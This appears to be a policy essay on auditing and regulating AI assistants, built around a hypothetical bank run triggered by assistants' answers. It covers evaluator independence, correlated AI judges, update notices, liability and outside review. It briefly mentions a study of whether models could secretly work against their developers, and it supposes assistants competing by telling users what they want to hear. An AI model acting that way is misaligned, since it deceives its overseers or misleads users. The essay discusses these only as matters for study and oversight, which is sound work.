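Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems, eight American ones and the EU's for large online platforms. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to check. For example, aviation regulators are directly involved at every stage, while private laboratories check most radio devices.

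Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive safety tests, especially those that require access to an AI model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could examine governance, security and performance on standard tests. They warn that auditors chosen by the company they audit tend to be lenient in order to be rehired, and suggest funding audits with both public money and industry fees.

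Their study describes who audits each industry but does not measure how well the audits work. They estimate that an American regulator would need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, and they count about 1,800 public staff for aviation and 30 for monitoring risk in financial securities. Although these figures seem to favor aviation's approach, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* cites aviation as a failure as well, because the American regulator had delegated much of its work to Boeing before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. In 2014 one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing certification work and reviewed the work of nine of them.

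The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of the money mattered by itself.

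Brundage and colleagues list similar options for AI, including payment by insurers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence, but they find insurers promising, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. However, insurers wanted high credit ratings when those ratings reduced the capital they needed, which suggests that the payer must bear the loss from a misjudged risk. In a bank run, much of the loss falls on the public fund that insures deposits. That fund would have a good reason to pay for research into what AI assistants tell depositors, although nobody appears to have suggested it.

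AI evaluators currently differ in how financially independent they are of the developers they assess. Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to work as an evaluator inside the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude as part of it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR, a non-profit evaluator, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which makes it less dependent on any one developer.

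Auditors can lack independence for reasons other than money. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that auditors increasingly use AI systems themselves, and that a system from the same family as the one under audit tends to fail in the same cases. If both learned to trust the website that started the rumour, the second will approve the first one's warning. Adding more AI judges helps less when their errors are correlated. By a standard formula, nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The paper therefore recommends grading auditors on how independent they are, instead of giving a simple yes or no.

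### New versions and track records

AI assistants need something like the EU rule that requires a month's notice of changes to rating methods, because one update can change millions of answers. If answers vary with the wording of the question and 70 per cent of the 60,000 depositors receive the warning, 17,700 withdraw and the bank survives. If an update raises the share to 90 per cent, 21,900 withdraw and the bank fails.

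A developer could put a fixed set of questions about banks to the old and new versions of its model and report any large shift before release. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for safety audits. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. They mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that lets outsiders detect when a model has changed. A month's notice would be too long for an update that fixes a security flaw. Notice of updates also would not help with an assistant that searches the news, because a rumour could change its answer overnight while the model stayed the same.

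Published track records are harder to apply to AI, because bank failures, like government defaults, are rare. Suppose an assistant's forecasts imply four failures a year among 1,000 banks when the true average is two. Even if the true average were four, about a quarter of years would have two failures or fewer, so one year's results could not reveal the error. A warning that itself caused a bank to fail would also count as a correct forecast.

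A published ranking can also distort what it measures. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six developers invest partly to improve their scores on published tests, and users and funders respond to the scores. Keeping the test questions secret brought most scores closer to user satisfaction but widened the gap on a few tests. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. If a regulator ranked assistants by how many bank failures they foresaw, the ranking might draw users to the assistant that warned of failures most often.

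A regulator could set limits on errors instead of publishing a ranking, but a developer may be able to pass separate limits by mixing models that each fail. Suppose an assistant may not give false alarms about more than 10 per cent of sound banks or false reassurance about more than 10 per cent of failing ones. One model gives 16 per cent false alarms and no false reassurance, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sends half its users to each model averages 8 per cent on each error and passes, without improving either model. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, prove that a regulator can keep out all non-compliant developers and keep in all compliant ones only if every mixture of failing systems also fails. Separate limits usually break this condition. A limit of 15 per cent on the sum of the two errors would satisfy it here, because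 each model and every mixture of them has a sum of 16 per cent.

A more useful record would show how AI answers influence users. Developers could randomly vary harmless features of those answers, such as whether the deposit insurance limit comes first or last, and publish how this affects what users do next. The search experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues shows that researchers can do this at modest scale. But results from calm periods may be a poor guide to what users would do in a panic. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to use evaluations to learn much about settings other than those in which researchers run them.

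### Controlled release

In the EU, rating agencies hold back sovereign ratings until the markets close. An AI assistant can't do the same with its answers, because frightened depositors would become more so if told to wait until Friday. Two other parts of the EU rules could still apply to assistants.

The ban on trading ahead of publication could carry over to AI. When 60,000 people ask an AI about the same bank, the developer learns of a panic before the bank's supervisor does, and a trader would pay well for that information. A law could treat a surge in such questions as inside information, as EU law treats an unpublished rating, and require the developer to alert the supervisor.

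The other is preparation. When questions about one bank suddenly multiply, the assistant could switch to an answer that staff had checked in advance, with the latest published accounts, the deposit insurance limit and a link to the supervisor. If this reduced the share of readers who withdrew from 40 per cent to 30, 18,000 people would withdraw and the bank would survive. But users may learn to recognise the prepared answer and treat it as an alarm, and the answer could not save a bank that was already insolvent.

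### Limits on reliance

Suppose 10,000 of the 24,000 people who withdraw after the warning have given a software agent permission to move their money whenever the assistant reports a risk. If the law required these people to confirm each large transfer, and half of them declined, 19,000 people would withdraw and the bank would survive. The rule would not affect the other 14,000, who read the warning and decided for themselves.

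Removing ratings from financial rules succeeded only in part, because institutions had relied on them for decades. Legislators can still prevent similar reliance on AI forecasts. The EU's ban on relying "solely or mechanistically" on ratings could extend to AI forecasts with little new drafting. Supervisors would also need each bank and fund to list the decisions that a model's output triggers automatically, since these triggers are in private software that outsiders can't see.

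Stellinga's warning about replacements applies here too. If funds stop their software from acting on an assistant's forecast but let it act on share prices, they may still all sell at once. Requiring human approval carries less of this risk, but Sarah Breeden doubts that people can approve every action, so it may be best to require approval only for large ones.

### Conditional answers

An assistant asked whether a bank is safe could answer conditionally, as central banks do when they publish scenarios. It could say that the bank's accounts show no sign of insolvency, that the bank can repay a fifth of its deposits in a day, and that the state insures deposits up to a certain amount. These statements stay true whether or not a run follows, whereas "the bank is safe" is true only if enough people believe it. Answering this way has almost no downside, and it tells depositors that their insured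 money is safe even if the bank fails.

Such an answer could still encourage withdrawals, however, because a depositor who reads that the bank can repay only a fifth of its customers may hurry to be one of them. Mentioning the insurance limit should calm people with small accounts, but those with large ones can work out from it exactly how much they could lose. Developers would have to test different wordings with little experience to draw on, because the Bank of England adopted scenarios too recently for anyone to judge the results.

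### Liability and a public mandate

Rating agencies gave more false warnings after the Dodd-Frank Act increased their liability. The developer of an AI assistant would have an even stronger reason to err towards warning. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a bank is already insolvent, and depositors could claim €100 million from the developer if the assistant had reassured them. The expected cost of reassurance is €5 million. A warning costs the developer nothing unless the bank can sue over it, and if the warning causes a run, the bank's failure will make the warning look justified. Liability for wrong answers would therefore push developers towards warnings, even when a warning could itself make the bank fail.

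Liability for carelessness would be less dangerous. Under a rule like the EU's for ratings, a court would ask whether the developer had been grossly negligent, for instance by letting the assistant give an anonymous post as much weight as a supervisor's statement. Depositors could win only if the developer had kept records of the assistant's searches and answers. They would also have to show that the answer, and not the rumour, made them act.

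A public mandate such as a central bank's is the hardest rule to transfer. A central bank serves the whole economy and gives nobody personal advice, while an assistant advises one person, whose interests may differ from everyone else's. If a depositor has far more than the insured amount and expects others to run, the best advice for that person is to withdraw the money at once, but giving everyone that advice would ruin the bank. A duty to protect financial stability would then conflict with the assistant's duty to the user. This conflict doesn't arise for people whose deposits are fully insured, so a legislature could safely require assistants to explain the insurance.

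### Outside review

Outside reviews of central banks led to reforms, although usually years after the mistake. A similar review of an AI assistant's role in a bank run would need to establish how many depositors asked it about the bank, what it told them and how many then withdrew their money. The developer has the conversations and the bank has the withdrawal records, so a reviewer would need a legal right to combine the two without identifying anyone.

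Stein and colleagues' category of "systemic impact" evaluations comes closest to this. It includes studies of how people interact with AI and audits of particular areas of society, though nobody has yet developed such audits. They note that this work needs social scientists and may require anonymised usage data.

Existing reviews don't have that access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and much the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company compared this to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR can publish without approval and can publicly challenge the redactions Anthropic requires. But customer data remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In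 AI Safety Push*. METR's staff could ask the model the depositors' question themselves, but they could not find out what 60,000 actual depositors had heard. METR also lacks a bank inspector's legal authority, since Anthropic chose it and can end the arrangement.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, Transluce will assess OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

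Reviewers also need the staff of the company they review to feel free to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this.

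### Do current laws and pledges cover influence?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to this kind of oversight. The European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and, since August 2026, fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Developers of the most capable models must also assess "systemic risk", which the Act defines partly by a model's reach and its effects on society as a whole. The Commission could argue that this definition covers an assistant whose answers set off bank runs.

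In practice, developers follow a voluntary code of practice that prioritises four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation covers influence that distorts people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. An honest answer that 60,000 people receive on the same evening falls under none of the four risks. Brundage and colleagues note that the code also requires outside evaluations if the developer can find qualified evaluators. When they wrote, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it.

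American measures are narrower. Illinois's audit law covers the precautions that developers of the most capable models take against severe harm. California's Assembly Bill 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors. These measures address the quality of checks on AI companies but don't require anyone to measure how much an assistant's answers influence its users.

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor. An assistant that told every depositor to withdraw their money could pass such an audit, because it would be doing what each user asked. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise describes outside evaluation as evidence about "critical capabilities and safety mitigations". Brundage and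 colleagues go a little further by including "emergent social phenomena" among the risks auditors should examine, but their examples are addiction and self-harm.

The table compares the ten rules. The last column is a judgement based on the record of ratings and central banks, since nobody has tried most of these rules on AI answers.

| Rule | Effect in the bank example | What remains | Fit for AI |
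|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | supervisor knows whom to call | the answer itself | fair, if based on influence |
| Separating commercial interests | no profit from a warning | honest errors | good, if it covers training |
| Notice of changes | shift in answers shows up before release | changes through live search | fair |
| Track records | little | warnings that come true by causing the run | poor |
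| Controlled release | checked answer in a surge, no insider trading | users may read it as an alarm | fair, in part |
| Limits on reliance | fewer automatic withdrawals | people who decide for themselves | good |
| Conditional answers | depositors see what is insured | fear among the uninsured | good, but untested |
| Liability | punishes careless answers | pressure towards warnings | poor, except for negligence |
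| Public mandate | explanation of deposit insurance | conflict with the user's interest | poor |
| Outside review | better answers next time | the first run | good, with data on use |

### Objections

Official recognition may entrench the largest developers, as it did the largest rating agencies. For AI assistants, that concentration would itself be dangerous, because the bank is safer when its depositors use different assistants. Suppose the 60,000 depositors are split evenly between three assistants. If one assistant gives the warning, 10,000 people withdraw their money, and if two do, 17,000 people withdraw. The bank fails only if all three give the warning. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving it, the risk of failure is 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if all the depositors use one assistant.

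Regulators can reduce this danger by attaching duties to registration but no privileges. If no rule gives a registered assistant's answers special weight, registration brings no advantage like the one Dominion gained from SEC certification. A threshold based on influence would also spare small firms the cost. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* also suggests limits on market share, though for private regulators. But more competition does not guarantee better answers. The paper cites Baghai and Becker's finding that after errors forced S&P to withdraw some ratings, it won back business by issuing more optimistic ratings than its rivals. Assistants could likewise compete by telling users what they want to hear.

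Another worry is that regulators will press for favourable forecasts. On the night of the rumour, the supervisor will want the assistant to reassure everyone, even if the supervisor privately doubts the bank. An AI law could copy the ban on regulators interfering with the content of ratings, and the duty to disclose any change made to a rating after a government has had advance notice of it. It could also require developers to publish officials' requests after a delay, as central banks do with meeting transcripts. These measures would not stop officials from privately phoning a company that hopes for government contracts.

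In the United States, free-speech protection may limit all these duties. Courts have often protected credit ratings as opinions, but the law on AI answers is unsettled. In a 2025 case about the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that the publisher of an impersonal investment newsletter need not register as an adviser, which suggests that an assistant giving personal advice would have less protection than a newsletter. The rules that carry over best are also the least affected by free-speech protection. A limit on what a bank's software may do with a forecast regulates the bank's conduct, and courts usually accept requirements to disclose plain facts, such as the deposit insurance limit.

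The hardest objection is that a duty to avoid harmful effects may permit dishonest answers. If a warning would ruin a bank, the duty seems to require reassurance even when the bank is insolvent. One reply is to let the developer weigh consequences only when either answer would come true if the assistant gave it. The bank in the example survives if depositors hear that it is sound, so the reassurance is honest. An insolvent bank will fail whatever depositors hear, so the assistant would have to say that the bank is in trouble or that it cannot tell.

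This works only if the assistant can tell sound banks from insolvent ones. Suppose 100 banks face rumours, 80 of them sound and 20 insolvent, and the assistant reassures depositors about all of them because it is unsure. One reassurance in five is then false. Once depositors learn this, they will discount the others, as Holden and colleagues predicted for agencies that favour good ratings. If 35 per cent of readers withdrew despite the reassurance, 21,000 would leave each bank and the 80 sound ones would fail as well. When the assistant doesn't know whether a bank is sound, a conditional answer is safer because it gives depositors the facts without claiming to know the outcome.
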